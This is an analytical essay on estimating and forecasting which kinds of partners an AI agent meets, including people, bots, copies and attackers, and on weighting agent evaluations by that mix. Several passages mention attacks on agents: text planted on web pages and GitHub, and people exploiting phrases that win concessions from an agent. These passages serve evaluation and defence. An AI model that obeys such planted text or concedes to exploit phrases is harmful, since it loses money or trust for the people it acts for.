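One objection to all of this is that the malicious share isn't fixed. Attackers go where attacks are worthwhile, and Google likewise says that they weigh costs against benefits. A weak agent attracts more attackers, and fixing its weaknesses drives some away. Making an agent easier to fool might therefore change the share of attackers among its partners, though it wouldn't normally change the share of copies.

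An old estimate of the share of malicious partners is most misleading when an agent develops a new weakness, because the weakness can attract more attackers. Suppose an agent obeys 2% of attacks, each successful attack costs $500, and 0.1% of its partners are malicious. The expected loss is one cent per encounter. If a new version obeys 20% of attacks, an analyst who keeps the old share will predict a loss of 10 cents. But if attackers notice and their share rises to 0.5%, the expected loss will be 50 cents.

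Although attackers respond to defences, the share of malicious partners can still be estimated for given defences and a given period, just as a town can have a burglary rate even though burglars respond to locks. For example, an analyst could report that 0.1% of an agent's page requests between September and November returned malicious pages, while the agent ran on a named model, ignored hidden comments and needed approval for payments over $50. If any of those conditions changes, the analyst needs a new estimate. Such an estimate is less useful for comparing two agents, because giving both the same malicious share assumes that attackers would treat them alike.

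How quickly the share changes after an agent improves depends on the kind of attack. A person running a live scam can move to another target the same day, while planted text stays until someone removes it. When Nakibly and Babo checked on 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks on GitHub were still online and unchanged, some of them months old, and only one of the attacked projects had deleted the text. A share measured last quarter may therefore still be roughly right for planted text, but for live attackers it is safer to measure again within days of a new release.

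## Forecasting the mix as agents become common

The methods above estimate an agent's partner mix in the recent past, but an evaluator usually needs the mix for the months when the agent will be in use, which can be very different. People who now shop for themselves may hand the job to an agent. A shop may replace the staff who answer its chat with an AI assistant, which changes the mix for every agent that visits. A new product can take over a market within weeks, as Muse did in September 2026. Partners also change how they treat agents once they notice they are dealing with one.

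### Extending a trend in log-odds

Suppose the share of AI agents among an agent's partners rose from 5% to 10% in a year. If the share kept doubling every year, it would reach an impossible 160% after four more years. Adding 5 points a year would take longer to pass 100%, but it assumes that adoption never speeds up.

A better method is to extend the odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the share. At 5% the odds are 1 to 19, or 0.053, and at 10% they are 1 to 9, or 0.111, so they grew by a factor of 2.11. Multiplying by 2.11 again gives odds of 0.235, which is a share of 19% (0.235 / 1.235). After two years the odds are 0.495 and the share is 33%. The logarithm of the odds rises along a straight line:

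ln(p_t / (1 − p_t)) = ln(p_0 / (1 − p_0)) + b × t

where b, the yearly growth, is here ln 2.11, or 0.75. Adoption follows this curve if agents keep a constant advantage that wins people over at a steady rate. The replicator dynamics in *CoopEval* work the same way for two models with fixed payoffs.

The forecast is much less certain than the shares it starts from. If each of the two shares came from 400 labelled records, sampling error alone would give the one-year forecast a 95% interval of 10% to 34%. The two-year range is wider, from 12% to 65%, because an error in the growth rate compounds.

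Some encounters may never move to agents, and early data can't show how many. If agents can reach at most half of all encounters, their share of that half went from 10% to 20%. Applying the method to that share gives forecasts of 18% of all encounters after one year and 28% after two, close to the 19% and 33% forecast without the ceiling. After five years, however, the forecasts are 47% with the ceiling and 82% without it.

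With more than two types, separate forecasts don't add up to 100%. Suppose that over a year people went from 70% to 60% of partners, scripted bots from 25% to 30%, and AI agents from 5% to 10%. Forecasting each alone gives 49%, 36% and 19%, or 104% in total. Extending the ratio of each type to one reference type and then rescaling avoids this. With people as the reference, bots went from 0.36 to 0.50 per person and agents from 0.07 to 0.17. Another year at the same growth rates gives 0.70 and 0.39, so the forecast is 48% people, 34% bots and 19% agents, which adds up to 100% apart from rounding.

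The forecast for an agent in use for a year needs to average the mix over that year, weighted by when the agent's encounters happen. As the share of agent partners rises from 10% to 19%, the simple average is 14%. If the agent's encounters double every quarter, most of them come late in the year and the weighted average is 16%.

### When both sides adopt agents

If 20% of buyers and 20% of sellers use agents, and buyers and sellers meet at random, both sides are agents in 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of encounters. At 50% each, the figure is 25%.

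| Share using agents, on each side | Agents on both sides | Agent on one side | People on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 64% | 32% | 4% |

Encounters between agents therefore start out rare and then grow much faster than adoption. Encounters between an agent and a person also grow at first, but decline once more than half of each side has adopted agents. Encounters between agents outnumber those between an agent and a person only after adoption passes two-thirds.

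A platform that wants to know how many of its deals will have no person on either side needs the product of the shares of buyers and sellers that use agents. For a buyer's agent, the chance of meeting another agent is still the sellers' share, which rises from 20% to 50%.

### Automated trading in futures markets

Futures exchanges have already been through a similar change. Their records tag each order as entered by a person or an automated system, so an analyst can sort trades by whether both sides, one side or neither was automated. Two economists at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) first published such a count in 2015. Mondaq's *CFTC Proposes Regulation AT on Automated Trading* cites CFTC figures showing that, in the two years to October 2014, automated systems took part in over 60% of volume and, in highly liquid products, were on both sides more than half the time.

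The second update, by Haynes and Roberts (2019), in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, compares the two years to October 2016 with the two years to October 2018. It allows a test of the product rule on real trades:

| Contract | Automated share of volume | Both sides automated | Automated share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live cattle | 46.1% → 60.4% | 22.1% → 37.0% | 21.3% → 36.5% |
| Crude oil | 60.4% → 69.4% | 38.1% → 49.9% | 36.5% → 48.2% |
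| Silver | 54.1% → 67.1% | 36.0% → 51.5% | 29.3% → 45.0% |
| E-mini Nasdaq 100 | 77.1% → 74.0% | 60.1% → 54.4% | 59.4% → 54.8% |

The rule works well for three of the four. The exception is silver, where automated systems met each other more often than random pairing would predict, and the assortment formula gives an r of about 0.25 among electronic trades. Exchanges match orders by price, not by sender, so meetings are close to random. The rule will probably fit less well for agents that choose their partners or that a platform pairs up.

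The odds of automation grew 1.77-fold in metals between the two periods, but only 1.13-fold in currencies, which were already 83% automated. Extending the metals trend for another four years would put metals at 87%, above the 84% that currencies had reached after their growth slowed. Growth may slow partly because some work is harder to automate. Automated systems handled 77% of ordinary trades in the E-mini S&P 500 contract but only 32% of spread trades, which combine two or more contracts. A forecaster can allow for this by extending the trend for each kind of work separately.

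The automated share also fell in one contract, the E-mini Nasdaq 100. It dropped by 3 percentage points while total volume rose from 134 million to 176 million contracts. A rising share doesn't always mean that more traders are adopting automation. In crude oil, automated trading by large traders rose from 42% to 54% of volume, while automated trading by small traders fell from 18% to 16%. Haynes and Roberts suggest that small traders may have shifted toward manual trading, or that small automated traders had grown into large ones.

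Estimates of automation differ even when every order is tagged. Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated* reports on another CFTC staff study that put automation at 91% in currencies and over two-thirds in livestock, both about 7 points higher than Haynes and Roberts found. The gap may be due to the different periods covered. The systems in these data predate language-model agents, so they are a useful precedent for how quickly automation spreads and how automated and manual traders are paired, but not for how agents behave.

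### The forecasting record

The best-known forecast about machines on the web predicts when bot traffic will exceed human traffic. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*, reports that in November 2025 Matthew Prince of Cloudflare expected this to happen in the second half of 2027. In March 2026 the company recalculated and moved the date to the first half of 2027. In May his staff told him it had already happened, and on 3 June he announced that bots made 57.4% of requests. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, dates the end-of-2027 forecast to March instead, but Prince's own post, quoted in FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026), supports Rijo's sequence of events.

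On these dates, the March forecast put the crossing at least nine months away, but it came in two. A change in what was counted probably explains much of the surprise. The June figure measures requests for HTML pages, as does the headline figure on Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*. Cloudflare's breakdown of HTML requests for 2025 shows that people made 43% at the start of the year and 47% on 2 December, so bots were already ahead by that count when Prince made his first forecast. Among all requests, people still led in June 2026.

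FlowingData notes that bots made up 30% of traffic nine months before the crossing and asks whether they will reach 90% next year. That 30% probably counts all requests, since Cloudflare said in its 2025 breakdown that Radar's shares covered all content types at the time. Comparing it with 57.4% would make growth look far faster than it was.

The choice matters for Prince's newest forecast, that bots will make about a thousand times as many requests as people by around 2031. (Cloudflare's finance chief, Thomas Seifert, made a similar forecast in August, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare chief says humans will soon be 'a rounding error'*.) To get there from 57.4%, the ratio of bots to people has to grow 3.75-fold every year. Extending the odds from each pair of figures gives very different results:

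| Comparison | Bots' share | Growth in the ratio per year | Bot requests per human request, June 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML requests in both | 53% (December 2025) → 57.4% (June 2026) | 1.4-fold | 8 |
| All requests in both | 30% (September 2025) → 34% (June 2026) | 1.3-fold | 1.8 |
| All requests, then HTML | 30% (September 2025) → 57.4% (June 2026) | 4.6-fold | 2,800 |

Only the faulty comparison gets near a thousand. A better argument for the forecast is that slow growth in total traffic can mask fast growth in a small part of it. Visits that AI services make in response to users' questions grew more than 15-fold in 2025, according to Cloudflare. Suppose these visits account for 0.2 of every 100 requests today, and people account for 43. At 15-fold growth a year, there would be 3 such visits for every 100 of today's requests after one year and 675 after three, even if nothing else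 changed.

That kind of growth can stop abruptly, though. AI crawling for search fell by about 40% in March 2025 and ended the year below where it started. Prince himself cautioned that all his earlier predictions on this had been wrong. A range of 2 to 1,000 bots per person reflects the uncertainty in the data, but it is too wide to be much use.

Even the date when bots overtook people in web traffic depends on who is counting. According to Osmonbekov, the French technology group Thales puts it in 2023. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) reports that bots made 68.6% of requests in North America in June, while people still led in Asia, Oceania and South America. To be checkable later, a forecast has to name its unit, data source and region in advance, and it should keep the same data source throughout.

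SiliconANGLE also attributes the whole 57.4% to AI agents, although most of those requests came from ordinary bots. An analyst who fitted a trend to that number would mostly be forecasting ordinary bot traffic rather than AI agents.

### How users, sites and other agents react

Extrapolating a trend assumes that the forces behind it stay the same, but the spread of agents changes them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) sorts reactions to agents into three kinds: people change their behaviour, institutions change their rules, and other algorithms retrain or adjust. In its hypothetical example, booking agents make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. Each side had learned from records of partners whose behaviour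 had since changed.

Some feedback loops speed up adoption. Users move to agents that perform better, as in *CoopEval*'s simulated switching. Osmonbekov describes another loop, from a July report by the research firm PitchBook. As companies build tools that let agents use their services, agents can do more work, so more people adopt them and more companies build tools. About a quarter of developers already design their interfaces mainly for agents.

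Other reactions slow the spread of agents. More than half of the developers in the same figures worry about agents getting in without permission. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) describes tools that let site owners see who is visiting, decide whom to admit, and charge for access.

Blocking changes the mix of partners an agent meets as well as the number. Suppose 20 of every 100 shops answer with an AI agent and 80 with a person or a script. If all of the first group admit buyers' agents but only half of the second do, a buyer's agent gets into 60 shops, 20 of which answer with AI. Blocking has raised the AI share of its partners from 20% to 33%, although no shop has changed how it answers.

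People can also avoid agents, by asking for a human or leaving the chat, or exploit them once they learn what an agent will concede. Someone who has found a phrase that wins a discount will come back and tell others. A log from the agent's first month would contain few such partners, however well the analyst sampled it. Trivedi and colleagues call this pattern self-undermining, because the harder a system exploits past regularities, the faster others adapt and make those regularities obsolete. They argue that the effect is stronger for more capable systems.

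Developers can react within days by changing an agent's behaviour, while laws, work routines and habits take months or years to change. Data from the first three months after a launch therefore capture the growth in use but little of the response from institutions, so a forecast based on them will often be too high if institutions then restrict agents.

Publishing a forecast can also affect the outcome. A shop owner who reads that most visitors will soon be agents may install an assistant to answer them or a tool to block them. Firms that sell such tools make many of the forecasts.

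### Systems built for human partners

In August 2026, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warned in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* that many customer service systems were built on the assumption that their users are people, which is becoming less true as consumers start to use agents to deal with them. The report suggests this will continue because a company's agent has to get past risk and compliance staff, while a consumer can simply decide to use one.

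If that is right, buyers' agents will spread faster than sellers' agents, so the mix of partners will change sooner for a shop's support agent than for a shopping agent.

Evidence from today's market points to much more limited use. The same report, drawing on talks with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, found that organisations mostly use agents internally, for jobs such as coding and research where staff or software can check the output. Few deliberately connect agents to one another. Customer-facing agents mostly follow a fixed handbook within strict limits. Agents placed only about one Black Friday order in 6,150. Coding accounted for about half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample.

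PitchBook estimates that agents could plausibly do roughly $20 trillion of work and now do about 1% of it. The start-up Forsy estimates that agents produce $36 billion of economic value a year, less than a fifth of the $200 billion implied by PitchBook's estimate. The two figures may measure different things, but either would make agents a small part of the economy. PitchBook analyst Rudy Yang told Osmonbekov that agents can't take a full part in the online economy until someone solves the problems of payments and liability.

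Agents' share of partners could grow quickly even if it is small today. Agent orders in Forter's data rose 16-fold in the 11 weeks to late November. If the odds of an agent order rose 16-fold every 11 weeks from one in 6,150, agents would place 40% of all orders by mid-July 2027. This projection could easily overstate the growth, because the original 11 weeks included Muse's launch and the busiest shopping week of the year, and neither will repeat every 11 weeks. A reasonable plan for a support agent is to assume mostly human customers for now, sample its partners often and test it against agents before they become common.

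### Keeping the forecast up to date

Because one line can't allow for a launch or a wave of blocking, it is better to write down a few scenarios and give each a probability. Here is an invented set for a market where agents now make up 10% of each side:

| Scenario for the next year | Probability | Growth in the odds | Share after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites block agents and payments stay difficult | 30% | 1.2-fold | 12% |
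| The recent trend continues | 50% | 2.1-fold | 19% |
| A popular new agent appears | 20% | 6-fold | 40% |

The probability-weighted average share is 21%, which is enough to estimate an agent's own mix. Estimating how often both sides are agents requires squaring each scenario's share before averaging, because the shares on both sides are likely to be high or low together. This gives 5.4%, whereas squaring the 21% average gives 4.4%. The third scenario accounts for more than half of the 5.4%, so its probability deserves the most thought.

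Old data should get less weight than new data. A common method halves a record's weight each time a fixed period, called the half-life, passes. Suppose samples of 400 records found agents at 10% six months ago, 20% three months ago and 30% now. With a half-life of three months, the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the weighted average is 24%. This is closer to the current 30% than the unweighted average of 20%, but it is still almost 6 points too low, which is more than the newest sample's 4.5-point margin of error. When a share moves this fast, the analyst should use the newest sample for the current level and the older ones only to estimate the trend. If the share is stable, pooling the samples gives a narrower margin. The analyst can choose the half-life by checking which value would have best predicted each following quarter in past data.

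A small weekly check between full estimates can show when the mix has changed. Suppose the last estimate put agents at 10% of partners, and someone labels 100 random encounters each week and raises an alarm if 18 or more are with agents. If the share hasn't changed, this will happen in only about 1% of weeks, or about once every two years. If the share has doubled to 20%, the alarm will come in the first week 73% of the time and within two weeks 93% of the time.

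Some events justify a new estimate before the alarm goes off, such as a big launch, a change in a large shop's or payment firm's rules on agents, a new version of the agent itself, or a sudden jump in agent traffic from one industry. Hale (2026), in *Agentic AI traffic from financial services industry doubles in a single month*, reported such a jump in June, and a bank that had estimated its mix in April would have had good reason to sample again. An analyst would also have good reason to do so if the labeller started to return "unclear" more often, since a new kind of partner may not resemble any it has labelled before.

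## Combining the estimates and weighting an evaluation with them

By this stage an analyst may have several estimates of the same mix. For example, a hypothetical firm whose purchasing agent emails suppliers for quotes might have a marketplace's records from last year, a phone survey of suppliers, and a labelled sample of the agent's own logs. The three will give different shares, but part of the difference will disappear once they measure the same thing.

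1. Put every source in one unit. The firm scores its agent per supplier conversation, so the analyst has to convert a count of messages, with a separate rate for each partner type.
2. Take one point of view. The agent is a buyer, so only the sellers in the marketplace's records count.
3. Correct each source's labels with that source's own error rates, as described earlier.
4. Bring older figures forward to the same months.

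Correcting each source before combining them can remove most of the disagreement between them. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reanalysed 1,302 runs by four web agents. Human experts judged 27.8% of the runs successful. An automatic checker underestimated this rate by 8.6 points, and a GPT-4o-mini judge overestimated it by 7.9 points. After Huang calibrated each against expert labels, their estimates were 27.9% and 27.8% respectively. The calibration would probably be less accurate for new agents, because it was fitted on other tasks in the same collection. Averaging the two raw estimates would have given 27.5%, but this is close only because their errors were opposite and nearly equal. Averaging would not correct an error that both sources share, as when two detectors both miss agents posing as people.

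### Weighting by relevance

The usual way to pool samples is to weight each by its number of records, which is right if they all come from the same population. But a marketplace's 10,000 conversations involve other buyers, and collecting more of them doesn't make them more like this agent's. If a source's figure typically misses the agent's true share p by an amount τ, its n records are worth about

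1 / (1/n + τ² / (p(1 − p)))

records from the agent's own logs. With p = 20% and τ = 5 percentage points, 10,000 outside records are worth 64 and 200 are worth 48. The analyst can estimate τ by comparing the source's past figures with the agent's own logs for the same months.

*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) recommends a similar approach for negotiation research, using large sets of negotiations between AI agents to map the possible results and smaller samples with people to find where the map is wrong.

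In this example, the analyst rounds the worth of the two outside sources down to 60 and 40:

| Source | Records | Worth | People | Scripted bots | Rivals | Copies | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace records | 10,000 | 60 | 45% | 40% | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Supplier survey | 200 | 40 | 57.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 3% |
| Agent's own logs | 400 | 400 | 56.25% | 22.5% | 12.75% | 6.75% | 1.75% |
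| Combined | | 500 | 55% | 25% | 12% | 6% | 2% |

If all 10,600 records had equal weight, the marketplace would decide almost everything. The combined mix would have 46% people and 3.0% malicious partners.

### Stating a belief as counts

A Dirichlet distribution expresses a belief about several shares that add up to 100%, as if the belief came from earlier counts. It has one number α_k for each partner type k. The expected share of type k is p_k = α_k / α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the α_k. The standard deviation of that share is √(p_k(1 − p_k) / (α₀ + 1)), so a larger α₀ means a firmer belief when the expected shares stay the same.

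The analyst's prior, their belief before looking at the logs, comes from the two outside sources. Multiplying one source's shares by 60 and the other's by 40, then adding the results, gives 50 people, 35 scripted bots, 9 rivals, 3 copies and 3 malicious partners.

The analyst updates the estimate by adding the new counts to the prior counts. The logs contain 225 people, 90 scripted bots, 51 rivals, 27 copies and 7 malicious partners, so the totals become 275, 125, 60, 30 and 10. Dividing each by 500 gives the combined row of the table. The 95% interval for the malicious share is about 1.0% to 3.4%.

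The analyst can add next quarter's records the same way, but should first shrink the old counts with the half-life method described earlier. If the half-life is one quarter, the 500 becomes 250 before the analyst adds the new records.

Corrected labels carry more error than perfect ones, so the analyst should enter the number of perfect labels that would give the same margin of error. In the earlier example, 1,200 labelled records gave a corrected share of 17.2%, with an interval as wide as about 250 perfect labels would give, so the analyst would enter about 250. A type with a prior count of zero that doesn't appear in the logs gets a share of exactly zero, which is too confident, so even an unlikely type needs a small prior count. A Dirichlet prior has only one overall strength, so it can't reflect that a marketplace may be a good guide to the shares of people and scripts but a poor one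 to the share of copies.

### Choosing between two purchasing agents

The firm is choosing between agents A and B. It has tested each against all five partner types and scored the results on a scale where 1 is the best possible deal and a fraud can lower the score by many points.

| Partner | Share | A's score | B's score | A's advantage × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.055 |
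| Scripted bots | 25% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Rival agents | 12% | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.012 |
| Copies | 6% | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.012 |
| Malicious partners | 2% | −2.0 | −0.2 | −0.036 |
| Weighted total | 100% | 0.701 | 0.682 | +0.019 |

A wins narrowly. The next question is how wrong each share would have to be to change that. If a type's share grows at the expense of people, the lead disappears at these points:

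| Type that grows | Estimate | A's lead is gone at | Encounters needed to tell the two apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bots | 25% | 44% | 20 |
| Rival agents | 12% | 21.5% | 45 |
| Copies | 6% | never | none |
| Malicious partners | 2% | 3% | 750 |

The last column is the number of perfectly labelled encounters at which the 95% margin equals the gap, calculated as 1.96² × p(1 − p) / gap². For this decision, the 400 log records are more than enough to settle the shares of bots and rivals, but too few to settle the malicious share.

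If the true share is 2%, even a sample of 750 has only about a 50% chance of ruling out 3%. A sample of about 2,000 has an 80% chance. If the labeller misses half of all attacks, both samples need to be roughly twice as large.

Nearly all further measurement should therefore go to the malicious share and A's score against attackers. Suppose A's average of −2.0 comes from losing 10 points in one attack out of five and nothing in the others. A's lead would disappear if the true average were −2.95, and it takes about 70 test attacks to reduce the margin of error to that 0.95-point gap. Running them takes much less work than labelling 2,000 conversations.

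Given the combined counts and these scores, B has about a 7% chance of being the better agent. Pooling all 10,600 records with equal weight would have put B ahead by 0.013.

Estimates can still disagree after all the corrections. Suppose the firm's fraud team also audits 1,000 of the agent's conversations and finds 40 attackers, or 4%, which is 2.25 points above the 1.75% in the log sample. Samples of these sizes would rarely differ by more than 1.8 points by chance. B wins by 0.019 at 4%, the same margin by which A wins at 2%. Compromising on 3% would give a tie, which neither source supports. The analyst should report a range of 2% to 4%, say that the choice between A and B depends on where in that range the true share falls, and find out whether the fraud team counted pushy but honest sellers as attackers or the labeller missed real ones.

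### Reusing old test results

The two agents' scores against each type don't have to be measured again when the mix changes. If, in a year, people make up 40% of partners, scripted bots 25%, rivals 21%, copies 12% and malicious partners 2%, the same scores give totals of 0.689 for A and 0.682 for B.

An agent's lead is a weighted average of its advantages, so an agent that leads at each of several mixes also leads at every blend of them. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, uses this to check a lead across a set of plausible mixes by testing only the set's corners. A leads at both this year's mix and the forecast mix, so it leads at every mix between them.

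Evaluators can also calculate the size of the smallest change in the mix that would reverse a ranking, which Huang calls the sign-flip radius. For A and B, that change moves 0.95 percentage points of the mix from copies, where A's advantage is greatest, to malicious partners. Huang counts both the share removed and the share added, so the radius is 0.019.

Huang applied new weights to the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified and found mostly that the ranking was uncertain. The benchmark tests coding agents on 500 problems from 12 software projects, some of which supply many more problems than others. Giving each project equal weight moved one agent's score by 12 points. However, among the 45 pairs of the top ten agents, only 5 had a clear winner that stayed the same under the new weights, and 39 had no clear winner. A firm comparing agents by reweighted scores should expect many ties.

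Reweighting also needs a score for every type in the mix. In the web-agent data, one model had no runs on a group of visual tasks, so no choice of weights could give its score on a mix that included them. Similarly, reweighting can't give an agent's score on a mix that includes copies of itself if the agent has never faced one.

As with the labelled records earlier, the total is most precise when each partner type gets tests in proportion to its share times the standard deviation of its results, rather than its share alone. If A's results vary by 0.4 with ordinary partners and by 4 with attackers, attackers should get about 17% of the tests, though they make up only 2% of encounters. An evaluator who wants a guaranteed margin for every type at once, and adds those margins up, gets a wider margin for the total. In Hait's simplified case with equal weights and five types, it is at least √5,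 or 2.2, times as wide, and narrowing it again takes about five times as many tests.

### When reweighting fails

Reweighting assumes that an agent's score against each type of partner stays the same when the mix changes. That assumption is false if the agent acts on what it expects of its partners.

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025), 28 models played a game won by the player whose guess is closest to two-thirds of the average guess. Lower guesses do better when the other players think further ahead. Of the 28 models, 21 typically guessed about 20 when told they were playing people and 0 when told they were playing AI models.

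The effect can be just as large when agents decide whether to cooperate. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, used the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They told nine models how similar their partner was, from 0% to 100%. Six models went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the stated similarity was 80%, then fell back to zero as the similarity rose further. A's score of 0.90 with copies may therefore hold only if A knows it is dealing with a copy, which most suppliers' emails won't reveal.

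Not every study finds such large effects. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models that they were playing a public goods game against themselves. This changed their average contributions by up to 4 points out of 10, in a direction that depended on their instructions. After the experimenters reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the rules each round, the largest change was 1.3 points. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that telling models they faced a copy or a person changed their written reasoning but had little average effect on outcomes. Players in these games only had to match or avoid each other's answers, so no one could exploit anyone else.

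People also behave differently when they know their partner is an AI. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 40% of participants cooperated unconditionally with an AI partner, compared with 15% with a human one. The most common strategy with a human partner, copying the partner's last move, didn't appear with the AI. A score from tests in which people thought the agent was human may not hold once they know it is an AI.

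Retraining on a new mix can change the scores themselves. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small agents to play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. Agents that played half their games against other learners and half against simple fixed strategies learned to cooperate. Agents that trained only against other learners ended up defecting, and so did agents that were told who their partner was.

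An evaluator can check for these problems by running the tests with two mixes of partners, giving the agent the same information about partners that it would have in deployment. If the agent's score against each type changes little between the two mixes, reweighting is probably safe.

The other common failure occurs when one type contains very different partners. Suppose A scores 0.90 with easy rivals and 0.30 with hard ones, and the two are equally common, so its average against rivals is 0.60. If rivals grow from 12% to 21% of partners and all the new ones are hard, that average falls to 0.47. A's total is then 0.662 instead of 0.689, and B scores higher.

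Scripted partners can differ even more. In Huynh and colleagues' game, scripted partners who always gave the maximum reached the shared target on their own, but five who always gave nothing made the target impossible to reach.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year of running online shops, in which agents bargain with 424 honest and 152 fraudulent suppliers. The honest suppliers follow six bargaining styles, and a model's rank among the 18 tested could change by up to 13 places from one style to another. Agents also chose whom to buy from, and the suppliers with the toughest style made up 11% of honest suppliers but received only 4.8% of the money spent with that group. The main score, a shop's assets at the end of the year, can't be reweighted to a market with 2% fraud, because the total doesn't separate what each type of partner contributed.

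Splitting types more finely helps only while each subtype has enough tests. *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026), a paper on reweighting in online experiments, rejects any result that relies on a group of fewer than 50 users. It also advises against the method when the rare group is the one under study.

### Whether to use an estimated mix at all

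The argument for weighting by the estimated mix is that a firm buying an agent for thousands of supplier conversations will get roughly the average result across the partners it meets. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends publishing scores weighted by deployment for a few standard settings, along with a measure of how much results vary, because uniform averages ignore how often users meet each task.

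The main objection to this weighting is that partners react to the agent. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a fixed test set doesn't change when a system improves, and they want evaluations with counterparts that adapt. This is a strong objection to using one estimate for years, and to trusting a low estimate of the share of malicious partners when the agent is easy to rob. It is weaker against an estimate with a date and a range. Evaluations with adaptive partners can also produce the scores against each partner type, but those scores still need weights.

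Others would weight all types equally. This prevents vendors from picking a mix that favors their own agents, keeps results comparable from year to year, and brings attention to new kinds of partners before they become common. But equal weights are also an assumption about the mix. In the example, they make one partner in five malicious, and B scores higher, 0.52 to 0.20. Splitting malicious partners into people and programs would raise their combined weight to a third.

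*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) makes the same point about tests of how long a task AI can complete, describing any set of weights as a choice of what to average over. It compares equal weights for tasks, equal weights for families of similar tasks, and a compromise that weights each family by the square root of its size. Square-root weighting of partner shares would give malicious partners 7% of the weight, and B would win by 0.084. Fixing the partner types and the mix before anyone sees the scores is a better protection against weights chosen to flatter a result.

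The third position is to ignore frequency and test the agent against the worst partner it could meet. This needs no estimate, and it suits cases where later gains can't make up for a loss. It also accounts for attackers, who will seek out weaknesses that an average score doesn't show. B wins this test, scoring −0.2 against −2.0. An agent that refused every deal would do even better, scoring 0 against attackers, but it would earn nothing from anyone else.

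*E-Commerce Bench* shows how costly this can be. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud and still finished the year with the most money, about ¥1.43 million after starting with ¥100,000. Claude Opus 4.7, which lost the smallest share of its spending to fraud, finished with ¥259,000. The simulated frauds were fairly mild, though. Short deliveries, for example, still brought at least 60% of the goods, and a supplier who could empty the firm's bank account would change the ranking.

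The estimated mix is the best basis for weighting the purchasing agent's evaluation, with a separate pass mark for attacks. An agent that could lose more money in one conversation than the firm can afford should fail regardless of its average score. Equal weights make more sense for a public benchmark whose users will deploy agents in many different settings.

### What a published estimate should state

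- Unit and side. Shares of page requests, conversations or purchases, and whether the agent was the buyer, the seller or something else.
- Period. The months the data cover, and whether the figures are measured or forecast.
- Setting. The agent's task, channel, country and defences, and whether it meets the same partners again. Repeated play, which brought the models in Tewolde and colleagues' tests 59% of the way to full cooperation, brought them at most 32% of the way when partners changed every round and players saw one another's records.
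- Label errors. The raw shares as well as the corrected ones, the error rates used, and how many known cases they came from.
- Ranges. An interval for every share, the weight given to each source, and any conflict left unresolved.
- Date. When the analyst made the estimate, and which events should prompt a new one.

For the purchasing agent, without the fraud team's audit, the entry on malicious partners might read: "Malicious partners appeared in an estimated 2% of the supplier conversations that the agent opened between September and November 2026 (95% interval 1.0% to 3.4%). The estimate was made on 4 December 2026 from 400 labelled logs and two outside sources counted as 100 more, assuming perfect labels. Agent A's lead over agent B disappears if the share is 3%."
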